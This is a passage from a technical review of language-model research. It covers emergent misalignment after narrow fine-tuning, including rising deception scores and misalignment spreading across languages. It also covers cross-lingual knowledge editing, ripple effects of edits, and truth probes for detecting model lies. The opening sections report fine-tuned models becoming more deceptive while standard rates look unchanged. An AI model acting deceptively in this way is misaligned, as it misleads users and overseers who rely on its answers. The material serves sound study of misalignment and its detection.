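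The usual rate reflected the overall size of the change fairly well, but not which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models fine-tuned on one set of wrong mathematics averaged zero on the eight questions, but their deception score rose by 0.31. A direction that brings the usual rate to zero could therefore leave a model considerably more deceptive than it was before fine-tuning, and none of the ablation results above rules this out.

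The two newest models were the least affected. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any behaviour, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reaches less of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B had a low average score of 0.079, but scored 0.425 for deception. A correction built on older models might therefore target behaviours that newer models learn less easily.

### Misalignment learned in English and tested in other languages

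Misalignment can also spread between languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, fine-tuned the 3.35-billion-parameter Tiny Aya models on insecure text in English, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment spread to all seven other languages. It spread more strongly to languages whose internal representations overlapped more with what appears to be a shared misalignment direction.

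The study reports no correction that spread across languages as the misalignment did. The geometry it reports suggests that ablating an English misalignment direction would work best in the languages to which misalignment spreads most easily. But this prediction calls for caution, because overlap did not reliably predict whether the English direction worked in the Bashkir refusal results. A direct test would be to ablate the English direction while the model answers in Hausa or Yoruba, and to count incoherent answers separately.

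## Editing a fact in one language and asking in another

A knowledge edit, unlike steering or ablation, is a small change to a model's weights, meant to replace one stored fact. A developer might use one to correct a false accusation against a real person, and would want the correction to hold in every language users write in. With the best-known editing methods, it usually doesn't hold in all of them. English edits often work in German but do little in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese. The methods are simple enough that researchers can calculate where the effect is lost.

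### A layer as a memory

Every transformer layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a two-step network that processes each token separately. The first step computes a long vector k from the residual stream. The second multiplies k by a matrix W and adds the result, Wk, to the stream. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat this second step as a memory, in which k is a key that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and Wk is a value that carries facts about it, such as its location in Seattle.

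Their evidence came from 1,000 factual prompts to GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They scrambled the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored parts of the original computation to see which made that answer more likely again. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads.

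Their editing method, ROME, works in three steps. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it does the following:

1. It averages the key at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with the name. This gives k.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k now retrieves v, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

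The change needed at the key is r = v − Wk, and the new matrix is

W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. C records which directions keys commonly occupy, and C⁻¹ keeps the edit away from them. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + r, which is v. For any other key k′, the output changes by r times the number kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k. That number should be near 0 for unrelated subjects and near 1 for other mentions of the Space Needle.

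MEMIT, a later method, edits many facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers and fits the new values as closely as possible overall instead of matching each one exactly. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint to this approach. It uses a sample of facts, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia, to estimate which directions existing keys use, and allows only changes that leave the outputs for those keys almost untouched.

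### Early tests in English and Chinese

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited models in English and questioned them in Chinese, and vice versa. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one. After English edits with the ROME method, a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA scored 94.6 on reworded English questions but 26.7 on Chinese ones, and only 6.8% of its Chinese answers were exactly right. After Chinese edits, it scored 81.8 on reworded Chinese questions and 24.2 on English ones.

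Another method tested, IKE, leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with some examples. English facts supplied this way scored 93.0 on Chinese questions. The model could evidently use an English fact to answer in Chinese, so the problem lay in writing the fact into the weights. But IKE also changed answers to unrelated Chinese questions, which overlapped with the original answers by only 36.2, compared with 89.1 after ROME.

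### English edits tested in four more languages

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis so far in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English and tested the edits in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Their main measure is efficacy, the share of facts for which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original answer. The table shows the results for Llama on CounterFact, a dataset that deliberately replaces facts with false ones. The last row shows how much AlphaEdit multiplied the odds of the new answer against the original, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

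| English edits | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, efficacy | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| MEMIT, efficacy | 5.2% | 13.0% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| AlphaEdit, efficacy | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| AlphaEdit, odds multiplied by | 2,600 | 100 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

How much the edit achieved in Urdu, where efficacy was 54.1%, depends on the figure before editing, which Verma and colleagues don't give. Fang and colleagues measured 7.85% for the unedited Llama 3 8B on English CounterFact. If Urdu had started there, the edit would have produced a large gain of about 46 percentage points.

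Other results from Verma and colleagues suggest a much higher starting point. Five of their settings changed the odds in Urdu by less than 5% on average, and efficacy in those settings was between 37.5% and 46.7%. In English, AlphaEdit applied to a later group of layers left the odds almost unchanged, and efficacy was 52.7%. These figures are only a rough guide, because large changes that cancel out could also produce an average near zero. But they suggest that AlphaEdit gained around ten points in Urdu, and the small change in the odds is consistent with that.

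MEMIT's results provide almost no evidence about transfer because its edits failed in English too. They cut the odds of the new English answer about 900-fold. The settings probably caused this, since Fang and colleagues report 65.7% efficacy for MEMIT on Llama 3 after 2,000 edits. ROME also had a weak effect in English on this dataset, raising the odds only 1.3-fold. It worked better in Gemma, where the odds rose 13-fold in English, 1.9-fold in German and 1.3-fold in Hindi, but hardly at all in Urdu and Chinese.

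The distant languages can be edited directly to some extent. When Verma and colleagues applied AlphaEdit to Llama in the language they were testing, the odds rose 2.3-fold in Hindi, 2.0-fold in Urdu and 3.3-fold in Chinese, all well above what English edits achieved. In German, however, a German edit raised the odds only 8-fold, compared with 100-fold for an English edit.

Verma and colleagues link the ranking of the languages to differences in structure, such as Hindi and Urdu putting the verb last, but their figures only partly fit this explanation. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar but different scripts, and in Llama a Hindi ROME edit raised the odds in Urdu by 7%, compared with a threefold rise from an Urdu edit. Script may therefore matter more than structure for ROME, and they cite earlier evidence that edits transfer better between languages that share a script. With AlphaEdit,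 however, Hindi edits worked as well in Urdu as Urdu edits did.

AlphaEdit on Gemma looks like an even bigger exception. English edits to CounterFact facts raised the odds by factors in the thousands in Hindi and Urdu. But Urdu edits raised the odds about 360,000-fold in English and only 7-fold in Urdu. An edit to a shared fact should work at least as well in its own language as in others, so these figures look more like a broad disturbance of the model than real transfer. Checking unrelated facts in each language would help settle this.

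### How an English edit misses its target

ROME's formula makes it possible to calculate what an English edit does to a Hindi question. Let k₁ be the English key for a subject and r₁ the change that the edit writes there. Let k₂ be the Hindi key for the same subject and r₂ the change that a Hindi edit would have written. At the Hindi key, the English edit changes the output by αr₁, where

α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁

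Here α is the share of the English change that reaches the Hindi key, not a steering strength. If α is close to 0, the edit has little effect when the question is in Hindi.

The edit can also fire and write the wrong thing. To measure this, split the Hindi change into a part along the English one and a part at right angles to it:

r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥

The difference between what Hindi needs and what it gets is then

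r₂ − αr₁ = (γ − α)r₁ + r⊥

The two parts on the right are at right angles, so Pythagoras gives the squared gap, measured relative to the English change:

|r₂ − αr₁|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|²

Suppose γ = 0.5, α = 0.08 and the orthogonal part is 0.8 times as long as r₁. The gap is then 0.42² + 0.8² ≈ 0.82. Without the English edit it would be 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89, so the edit reduces the gap by less than a tenth. Even the best value of α, 0.5, would leave a gap of 0.64, because no multiple of r₁ can supply the orthogonal part. Raising α to 1 would bring the gap back to 0.89, because the edit would then write twice as much of the English change as Hindi needs.

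In Llama, α peaks at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German and stays below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The next table gives the average values at layer 20, where Verma and colleagues applied ROME. Its last two rows are approximate because they come from applying the formula to those averages.

| | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (share of the English change that arrives) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
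| γ (share of the English change needed) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Relative length of the orthogonal part | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Squared gap with no edit | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| Squared gap after the English edit | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The edit closes about 15% of the gap in German, 4% in Chinese and 1% in Hindi and Urdu. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the orthogonal part.

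Editing many facts together adds another problem, because the Hindi key for one fact can trigger the English edit for another. Verma and colleagues measure the ratio of the total size of these wrong responses to that of the right ones. For MEMIT, it was between 4 and 5 in German and between 8 and 20 in Hindi and Urdu. In a batch of 50 facts, each key can trigger 49 wrong edits, so a ratio of √49 = 7 would mean that a typical wrong response is as large as a right one. Hindi and Urdu keys therefore seem to trigger their own edit no more strongly than they trigger the others.

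### How much the orthogonal part matters

Verma and colleagues treat the orthogonal part as the main barrier to transfer. They first checked whether it was large because of a poor choice of layer. For each of 82 facts, they picked whichever of seven layers made the orthogonal part smallest, using information from the target language that someone editing in English wouldn't have. The orthogonal part's relative length fell only from 0.86–0.93 to 0.77–0.80.

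A comparison within English is less favourable to their interpretation. For 21 facts, they also computed the change ROME would write for an English paraphrase and for a version with the relation reversed ("Y is the capital of X" in place of "The capital of X is Y"). The orthogonal part was 0.72 for the paraphrase and 0.83 for the reversal, compared with 0.83 for German, 0.92 for Urdu, 0.94 for Hindi and 1.03 for Chinese. Translation into the more distant languages does add to the mismatch, but when the figures are squared, paraphrasing in English produces more than half as much mismatch as translating into Hindi.

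The search for v probably has many good solutions, so two searches for the same fact can end at quite different values of v. An edit can still work despite this. Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit's English edits succeeded on 94% of reworded English prompts in Llama 3. As with steering vectors, changes in different directions can have similar effects.

The gap also predicts behaviour only weakly. Verma and colleagues compared it with how much worse an English edit did than an edit in the target language, and found rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22. These are reliably above zero but leave most of the variation unexplained.

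### Lining up the keys

If English edits failed in Hindi only because a subject's name produces different keys (MLP activations) in the two languages, making the keys more similar should fix the problem. Verma and colleagues retrained layers 16 to 25 so that a subject's name produced similar keys across languages, but different keys from other subjects. They trained on facts from one dataset and tested on CounterFact. The table shows the results for ROME at layer 20 in Llama.

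| | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α before and after realignment | 0.21, 0.86 | 0.03, 0.62 | 0.02, 0.52 | 0.09, 0.58 |
| Orthogonal part before and after | 0.91, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Efficacy before and after | 72.6%, 61.2% | 49.6%, 50.2% | 46.7%, 59.2% | 33.6%, 39.5% |
| Odds multiplied by, before and after | 1.5, 3.3 | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.82, 0.86 |

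The two measures of success give conflicting results. In German, efficacy fell even though the edits now had a larger effect on the odds. Efficacy rose by 12.5 points in Urdu, where the odds hardly changed. Retraining probably changed which answer the model preferred before any edit, and efficacy reflects both that change and the effect of the edit. The change in odds is the better measure because it is calculated by comparing the same model before and after editing.

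The results after realignment support Verma and colleagues' view more strongly than the size of the orthogonal part does. English edits now raised the odds of the new answer 4.3-fold in English and 3.3-fold in German. In Hindi, 62% of the English change now reached the key, but it did not favour the new Hindi answer. Activating the edit was therefore enough for German but not for Hindi, where the English change seems to have the wrong content.

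Realignment also damaged the model. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in every language on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The damage soon grew with further training. In Gemma, Urdu perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from about 15 to nearly 300 by the fifth pass through the data.

### Nearly orthogonal edits in Chinese and English

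Most tests of this kind translate English facts, but *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) starts from Chinese ones. Hu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write 1,010 facts in subjects such as Chinese literature and history, with English versions checked by bilingual reviewers. They then made 1,000 edits at a time and measured how many tokens of each new answer the edited model got right.

| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
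|---|---|---|
| Chinese edits | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English edits | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Edits in both languages | 63.2% | 72.7% |

MEMIT's edits probably didn't carry over between English and Chinese in either direction. PMET, another method in the study, scored about 20% in English and 42% to 43% in Chinese, whichever language the edit was made in. It seems to have changed almost nothing, so these are probably close to the unedited model's scores. That baseline difference probably explains why English edits appear to carry over better than Chinese ones.

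Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes themselves at layer 12. The cosine similarity between the Chinese and English changes was 0.027 to 0.042, and they conclude that the two languages store knowledge in separate subspaces. That conclusion goes too far. For a single fact, the weight change is r multiplied by a row vector that depends on the key, so

cos(Chinese change, English change) = cos(r₁, r₂) × cos(C⁻¹k₁, C⁻¹k₂)

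The product is near zero if either factor is small. Verma and colleagues' averages for Chinese imply a cosine of about 0.29 between r₁ and r₂, so for the product to be 0.03 to 0.04, the cosine between the keys would have to be about 0.1. This comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but it suggests that much of the near-orthogonality could come from the keys used to look up the fact in each language rather than from what the edit writes.

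When Hu and colleagues edited in both languages at once, the combined change was almost the sum of the two separate ones (cosine above 0.976), and each language kept nearly all of its own gains. Because the edits are nearly orthogonal, a team can correct a fact in several languages without the corrections cancelling out, provided each edit works on its own. Chinese edits with MEMIT did not work in Mistral-7B. They lowered Chinese accuracy to 7%, compared with 34% after English edits, and editing in both languages left it just as low.

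Making many edits can also be a problem. AlphaEdit's accuracy on the Chinese facts fell to 2% after 1,000 Chinese edits in Llama 3, whereas Fang and colleagues report 99% efficacy after 2,000 English edits. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap, so the method may be sensitive to its settings or to the language. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) adapts AlphaEdit's constraint to a series of edits in different languages, and reports some transfer to languages in which no edits were made.

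### What the proof rules out

Translating every fact into every language is laborious, so a shortcut would be useful. One could try to calculate the Hindi change from the English one. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on this. For any function f that turns r₁ into a corrected change,

average of |r₂ − αf(r₁)|² ≥ η × Var(r₂)

where Var(r₂) is the variation in the Hindi changes across facts and η is the share of it that r₁ and α can't predict. If η is near 1, no such correction can do much better than writing the same average change for every fact.

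The inequality is a standard result about prediction, and its strength depends on η. Verma and colleagues estimated η with a linear model, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. At layer 20, the best of these explained 3.6% of the variation in German, 2.8% in Chinese, 1.2% in Hindi and 0.8% in Urdu. The agreement between such different methods is persuasive, but a better predictor might still exist, especially one trained on more facts.

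The proof covers corrections that use only the English change. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do better if it also used the Hindi key, the wording of the question or the Hindi translation of the answer. The limit applies to the gap inside the model, not to the model's answers, and even a large gap may leave those answers unchanged.

### Training a model to use edits across languages

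An early alternative was to train the editor on several languages. *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022) did this with learned editors, which are separate networks that calculate the weight change. This training narrowed the gap between languages, though the overall gains were modest.

Later methods put new facts in the prompt instead of editing them into the weights. *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023) keeps new facts in a database, finds the one that matches a question, even if the two are in different languages, and adds it to the prompt. In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) also train the model to use such facts. Their method, X-KDE, first fine-tunes the model on examples that combine an edit in one language with a question and answer in another, along with unrelated questions whose answers should stay the same.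 It then trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, because the model sometimes replied in the language of the edit.

The table shows how well answers matched the new fact after English edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. Like X-KDE, LTE trains a model to use retrieved edits, but it lacks X-KDE's cross-lingual training.

| Method | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 | 50 | 35 |
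| IKE | 100 | 68 | 54 |
| LTE | 100 | 77 | 62 |
| X-KDE | 100 | 95 | 90 |

The Thai figures come from a separate test covering English and 11 other languages, in which X-KDE averaged 90 and LTE 79. Both methods give the model the new fact, so the gap suggests that cross-lingual training helps a great deal. ROME's score of 50 in Chinese probably isn't a sign of partial transfer, because a form of fine-tuning that barely worked even in English scored 52.

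X-KDE had little effect on unrelated facts, scoring 90 in English and 95 in Chinese for keeping the original answers. It also performed much better than MEMIT with 1,000 edits. The training lowered English scores on two tests of common sense by about five points, but the average over nine tests of general ability in both languages rose.

These results don't contradict Verma and colleagues, who analyzed edits to the weights. X-KDE keeps the new facts in a memory outside the model, so each correction works only while the model is connected to that memory. This suits a company that runs its own chatbot. But if the company releases the weights, anyone who runs them without the memory will get the old facts in every language, including English.

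## Editing one fact and its effect on related facts and categories

Even in a single language, changing one fact usually changes others. If a musician turns out to have another brother, the musician is also that brother's sibling, while the musician's mother stays the same. The usual tests of an edit cover rewordings of the new fact and facts about other subjects, so they miss most of these effects. Tests that cover related facts show that edits often fail to update facts that should change, and damage facts that should stay the same.

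### Six tests around one edit

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests each edit with questions about related facts. One example edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
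| Logical consequence | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Two steps, through the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Two steps, through the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Other answers kept | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Other relations kept | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

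The benchmark contains 2,000 facts recently added to the public database Wikidata, and false edits to 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. It scores only edits that worked on the edited fact, and only questions the model could answer correctly before the edit, so a low score can't be the result of the model never having known the answers.

ROME, MEMIT and an older editor called MEND averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. Logical consequences were especially hard for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more connected facts that need to change.

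Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights with ROME. On popular facts in the first LLaMA model, prompting scored 57.2% on logical consequences and 78.0% on keeping other relations, compared with 22.0% and 20.6% for ROME. In a sample of 200 ROME failures in this model, the model gave the original answer in 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest.

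### Later scores and what the zero means

AlphaEdit, which protects existing facts more carefully than ROME, does very well on some of these tests and fails others completely. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) compared it with the paper's own editor, also called SUIT, on 100 single edits to popular facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used 120 such edits to compare ROME with MEGA, which steers activations instead of changing weights. MEGA learns a map from activations on prompts for the old fact to activations on prompts for the new one, and applies it in the middle and late layers whenever a prompt is similar enough to the edited fact.

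| Test | AlphaEdit | SUIT | ROME, Llama 2 7B | MEGA, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 100% | 100% | 73% | 64% |
| Logical consequence | 21% | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Two steps, through the new answer | 48% | 50% | 20% | 7% |
| Two steps, through the subject | 0% | 0% | 4% | 25% |
| Other answers kept | 100% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Other relations kept | 60% | 50% | 53% | 33% |

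The two studies chose their edits differently, so the fairest comparisons are between the first two columns and between the last two.

The zeros probably occur because these editors attach the new fact to the key that the model computes at the subject's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the model doesn't compute that key at the edited layers. It may still work out that the founder is Prince, but probably only after the layers that hold the edit.

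In 2023, however, Cohen and colleagues reported an average of 38% for ROME on this test in GPT-2, whereas Cao and colleagues found 0% in the same model. The 38% average also covers recent and random facts, which may be easier. It might include some false successes too, because the right answer is the new sibling's name, and a model that has started giving that name in reply to almost any question would pass.

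MEGA's 25% improves on ROME's 4%, and in GPT-2 MEGA reached 45% against ROME's 0%. But for each edit, MEGA's training prompts included ten logical implications of the new fact, so some of the gain may come from training on these implications rather than from the edit spreading to related facts by itself. MEGA's edits also succeeded less often than ROME's in Llama 2 (82% against 99%) and damaged more of the subject's other facts.

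Prompting gave less encouraging results in this comparison than in 2023. In Llama 2, IKE, which adds the new fact and worked examples to the prompt, scored 5% on aliases and 0% on two-step questions through the subject, while keeping 86% of other relations. The examples may have taught the model to apply the new fact only when a question closely matched it. Putting a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will reason from it.

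### Damage to facts that should stay the same

RippleEdits drops questions the model couldn't answer before the edit, so an edit that did no damage would score 100% on the subject's other relations. AlphaEdit scored 60%, so after its edits the model failed about 40% of the questions about those relations that it had answered correctly before.

SUIT was meant to reduce such damage, and it did on a different test, CounterFact. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, it preserved 74.2% of the tested facts about other subjects, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. But it was worse than AlphaEdit at preserving other facts about the same subject. SUIT removes the parts of the key that many subjects share, which should prevent an edit about Prince from changing facts about other musicians. It can't prevent an edit about Prince's sibling from affecting answers about his mother in the same way, because both questions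 use nearly the same key. A developer correcting a false accusation against someone would need to check other facts about that person, even if the editor has an excellent score for preserving facts about other people.

The perfect scores for keeping other answers offer limited reassurance, because RippleEdits has only about one such question for every two popular edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found 100% on this test under every condition it tried, so the test barely distinguishes between methods. The study also warns that, across the whole benchmark, a method that succeeds only on easy edits could look better than one that also succeeds on hard ones, because each method's scores cover only the edits that worked, which ranged from 18 to 99.

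Editing looks more damaging when damage is counted more broadly. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five editors to GPT-J and sorted the RippleEdits questions by whether the edit should change their answers.

| Editor | Should change, and did | Should stay, but changed |
|---|---|---|
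| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, the editing methods disturbed facts that should have stayed the same slightly more often than they updated facts that should have changed. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did best on both measures, so a method can update more of the facts that should change without disturbing more of the others.

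### Similar gradients as a predictor of spread

Testing every fact after every edit is impossible, so it would help to know in advance where an edit will spread. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a predictor called GradSim. It uses gradients, which give the effect of a small increase in each of the model's weights on the probability of an answer. For facts x and y, with questions q and original answers a, it is

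GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

A short calculation shows why this could work. Suppose an edit moved the weights a small distance ε along the gradient for x. The probability of y's answer would then change by about

ε ∇P(a_x | q_x) · ∇P(a_y | q_y)

This is large and positive when the gradients are long and point the same way, and about zero when they are at right angles. Real edits match this description only loosely, because they aren't small gradient steps and they replace the original answer instead of strengthening it.

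Qin and colleagues tested the idea with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mostly on popular facts from RippleEdits. They measured spread in three ways: how many of 50 sampled answers contained the right one, how much the edit raised the log-probability of the right answer, and that rise as a share of the rise for the edited fact. GradSim correlated with spread, by as much as 0.85. However, the results fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either.

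### Why contradictions can spread

GradSim depends on how a model computes two answers, and logic enters only if the model's computations reflect it. For a single token and a single MLP matrix of the kind ROME edits, the gradient is gkᵀ, where k is the key and g is the change in the layer's output that would raise the answer's probability fastest. The similarity is then

GradSim = cos(g_x, g_y) × cos(k_x, k_y)

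Two facts score high if the model looks them up with similar keys and if similar outputs make their answers more likely. Such facts could be related, unrelated or contradictory.

Negation is the clearest case. Suppose an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The prompts "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" are identical through the name. These models read left to right, so the key at the name is the same for both prompts, and the edit makes the same change there. Only later computation can take the "not" into account. In the experiments, both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 still answered "Syria" to the negated prompt, and the gradients for the two statements were very similar.

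In their conclusion, Qin and colleagues link such failures to low GradSim, but negation fails because the similarity is too high. Low similarity fits another of their cases better. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", so the edit affected the related question but produced the wrong answer. The gradient for the edited fact was much more similar to the gradient for answering the language question with "Syria" than with "Arabic".

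Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, 2026) tested whether GradSim also predicts effects on unrelated facts. They used five editors on three models, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model, and measured how much editing one fact changed the output for the other. GradSim's rank correlation with this change was 0.31 to 0.69. A simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the two facts' activations at the last token of each subject's name in one middle layer, did better, at 0.70 to 0.92. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise correlations, so both measures might do less well on randomly chosen facts.

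These results seem to conflict with those of Qin and colleagues, who found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. This is probably because Qin and colleagues measured whether the right answer became more or less likely, while Baser and colleagues measured the size of the change in either direction. Similarity may predict that an edit will disturb a fact, but not whether the disturbance helps or hurts.

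Huang and colleagues found that facts that should change after an edit did so more often when their keys were moderately similar to the edited fact's key, but less often when the keys were very similar and the right answers differed. Damage to other facts increased with key similarity and was greater where many facts had similar keys. These findings are correlations, but they suggest that similarity could help people choose which facts to test after an edit. People would still have to decide which of those facts should have changed.

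### Moving one item to another category

Categories provide a cleaner test of consequences, because membership implies many properties at once. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 edits that moved subjects into new categories without specifying the properties those categories imply. For example, they edited a model to classify Siamese cats as dogs, then asked it what sound a Siamese makes, with "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo" as possible answers.

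| Llama 2 7B | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | New fact in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category given | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

ROME moved the properties that should have changed about 40% of the way from the unedited model's score to the human score. Part of the shortfall comes from edits that failed outright. If those left the properties at the unedited level, the successful edits would average about 51%, still far below what people managed when asked to imagine the same change. The gap was clearest with fine-tuning, where the model almost always gave the new category but did no better than guessing on the properties that came with it.

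Powell and colleagues note that the editors did better on properties that should stay the same than on those that should change. This comparison makes the editors look better than they are, because an edit that did nothing would score 78% on the properties that should stay the same. Edits carried over slightly better for unfamiliar subjects than for familiar ones, with ROME scoring 45% and 40% respectively.

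### Redefining a whole category

If editing one item at a time is too slow, a developer might hope to edit a category and have the change carry over to its members. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ConceptEdit, a dataset of 452 concepts and 8,767 instances. Each edit replaced one concept's definition with another's. For example, if "publisher" no longer means a company that prints and distributes media, the model should no longer classify Victoria University Press as a publisher.

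The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model when the new definition came from a distant kind of concept. The first column is the share of the new definition's tokens that the model predicted correctly. The second is the net share of instances that left the concept.

| Method | New definition | Instances that left |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 91.8% | 34.5% |
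| MEMIT | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| New definition in the prompt | 88.7% | 2.2% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to recite the new definition but barely changed which instances it judged to belong to the concept. ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of these judgements, but only 11% to 17% in Mistral-7B. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) likewise found that instances mostly kept their old membership after ROME edits. It also found that repeated edits to concepts harmed a model's general abilities faster than repeated edits to facts.

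Wang and colleagues traced which components affect the model's answers and offer a possible explanation. For the concept "publisher", early attention layers mattered most when the model had to connect an instance with the concept, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit MLP layers. The model may also retrieve the fact that Victoria University Press is a publisher without using the definition.

The low score for prompting complicates this account, because prompting had almost no effect even though it does not change the weights. When asked whether a press is a publisher, the model may be using the word in its ordinary sense. ConceptEdit has no human baseline showing how often people would do the same, so TAXI is better evidence that edits do not carry over to the facts they imply.

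### Correcting false beliefs one at a time

None of these experiments removes dangerous knowledge, so they can't show whether removing one dangerous fact would leave related ones usable. They are more relevant to correcting false beliefs, though most of them replace true facts with false ones instead of the reverse. Powell and colleagues warn that inconsistent edits made for safety could give developers false confidence, and their reversed questions show how this might happen. After an edit meant to make the model treat Labradors as cows, they asked it to name a type of cow. ROME's success rate was 78% on ordinary questions but 10% on reversed ones, so a developer who tested only questions that begin with the subject would miss the inconsistency.

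Cao and colleagues also tested whether an edit survives a challenge. They gave the model the new answer, said that it couldn't be right, and asked the model to reconsider. In Llama 2, this lowered ROME's success rate on CounterFact from 100% to 3%, while MEGA's went from 99% to 100%. A user can therefore make the model abandon an edited fact with a few short sentences. This doesn't show that the old belief came back, because the researchers had told the model to answer something else. MEGA probably resists because it keeps steering towards the new answer whenever the prompt is close enough to the edited fact.

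A more thorough approach edits a fact's consequences along with the fact. Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, first lists related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. It then chooses new values for the edited fact and its consequences together, and limits the changes most likely to disturb the facts that should stay the same. On RippleEdits, JNO improved measures of both how well edits spread to related facts and how well other facts were preserved by at least 7%. But it can update or protect only the facts on its list. It also abandons an edit when the planned values don't produce the intended answers well enough, which avoids some damage but leaves the false belief in place.

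## Probes for truth and knowledge across topics and entity types

A truth probe uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Unlike a knowledge edit, it leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can't label statements on every topic, so they train the probe on a few topics and hope it also works on others, and on lies the model tells without being told to. Truth probes usually work on new topics, but they are much less reliable on new kinds of lies. Even a probe that ranks new examples correctly may need a new threshold for separating true from false.

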